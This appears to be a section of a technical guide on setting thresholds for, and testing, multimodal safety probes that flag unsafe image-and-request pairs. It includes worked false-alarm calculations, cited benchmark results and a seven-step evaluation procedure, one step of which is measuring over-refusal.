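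### Setting a threshold on harmless traffic

A model's default cut-off between safe and unsafe is often poorly placed. In Barrios and Barrios's tests on MSSBench, Qwen3.5-2B gave the unsafe scene the higher score in 88% of pairs but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40%. Its scores often ranked the two scenes correctly even when the cut-off mislabelled at least one of them.

A builder can set the line from harmless requests alone. In an invented example, the aim is to flag at most 1% of harmless requests:

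1. Collect 2,000 recent requests that people have checked and found harmless, none of them from the probe's training data.
2. Score them all and sort the scores. One per cent of 2,000 is 20, and the 20th highest score is 0.81, with the next at 0.80.
3. Set the threshold at 0.81, so that the safeguard flags exactly 20.
4. Test it on 1,000 other harmless requests. It flags 13, or 1.3%.
5. Test it on 200 unsafe requests. It flags 46, or 23%.

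The rise from 1% to 1.3% is normal, because with 20 scores above the threshold, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 0.6% to 1.5%. With only 300 harmless requests, three scores would be above the threshold, and the true rate could be between 0.2% and 2.4%.

If the service handles 10,000 requests a day and 20 are unsafe, the safeguard will catch about five and raise about 130 false alarms. The builder can now decide whether a mild warning would be better than a refusal, or whether the probe is worth using.

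Setting the threshold at the average score of a batch of requests avoids the labelling, and Barrios and Barrios found that it works well when half the scenes are unsafe. When one in ten was unsafe, accuracy on MSSBench (weighting safe and unsafe scenes equally) fell from 82.6% to 75.4% for their best pair of models. When all the scenes were unsafe, the rule flagged barely half of them, because some scores always fall below the average.

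One threshold may not suit every situation either. On VSCBench, Barrios and Barrios compared each picture's score with the average score of other pictures shown with the same question. This raised accuracy by 6.8 points more than using pictures from mixed questions did. A service that gets the same few questions repeatedly, such as a kitchen assistant, could try this, but the comparison pictures must include both safe and unsafe scenes.

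### A test procedure

The order below puts the tests that can disqualify a probe before the ones that measure how useful it is.

1. **Separate the images.** Put every copy of a photograph, including resized ones, on the same side of the split between training and test. Convert all images to one size and format. Then train simple classifiers on colours and on the original file properties. If either does well, fix the data before testing the probe.

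2. **Build matched pairs.** Use the same picture with a safe and an unsafe request, and the same request with a safe and an unsafe picture. Train one probe with a grey picture and another with a neutral request, to find out how far each input goes alone. If the danger is text in the image, add a version with scrambled characters.

3. **Run the four-way test.** Count how often the unsafe case ranks first, and compare the result with 50% and with a probe on separately encoded inputs. Keep some phrasings of the harmless request out of training. Add groups in which each scene makes a different action dangerous.

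4. **Set the threshold on harmless traffic.** Choose the acceptable rate of false alarms before looking at the unsafe cases. Once the threshold is set, leave it alone for the remaining tests.

5. **Try another test set.** Choose one that other people built from different sources. Look at the AUROC first, because a new threshold can help only if the probe still ranks danger above safety. If it doesn't, the probe needs training examples from the new source.

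6. **Measure over-refusal.** Test the whole system, not just the probe, on ordinary requests, sensitive but harmless ones, and harmless questions about hazardous scenes. Repeat some of them with no image and with blank images of different colours and sizes. Run the same requests without the safeguard, so that it doesn't get the blame for refusals the model would have made anyway.

7. **Use a judge beside phrase matching.** A phrase count is cheap and repeatable, but the steering audit showed how much of an apparent gain can vanish when a language model reads the answers. Judges differ too. For the same Qwen3.5-2B answers about unsafe scenes, Barrios and Barrios report that GPT-6.1 Sol found a warning in 65% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 45%. Use the same judge before and after adding the safeguard, and have two people label a sample of about 100 answers without knowing which system wrote them. For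 the spoiled dish, they should check that the answer warns about the mould, since a general reminder to handle food carefully could satisfy a judge and still leave someone ill.
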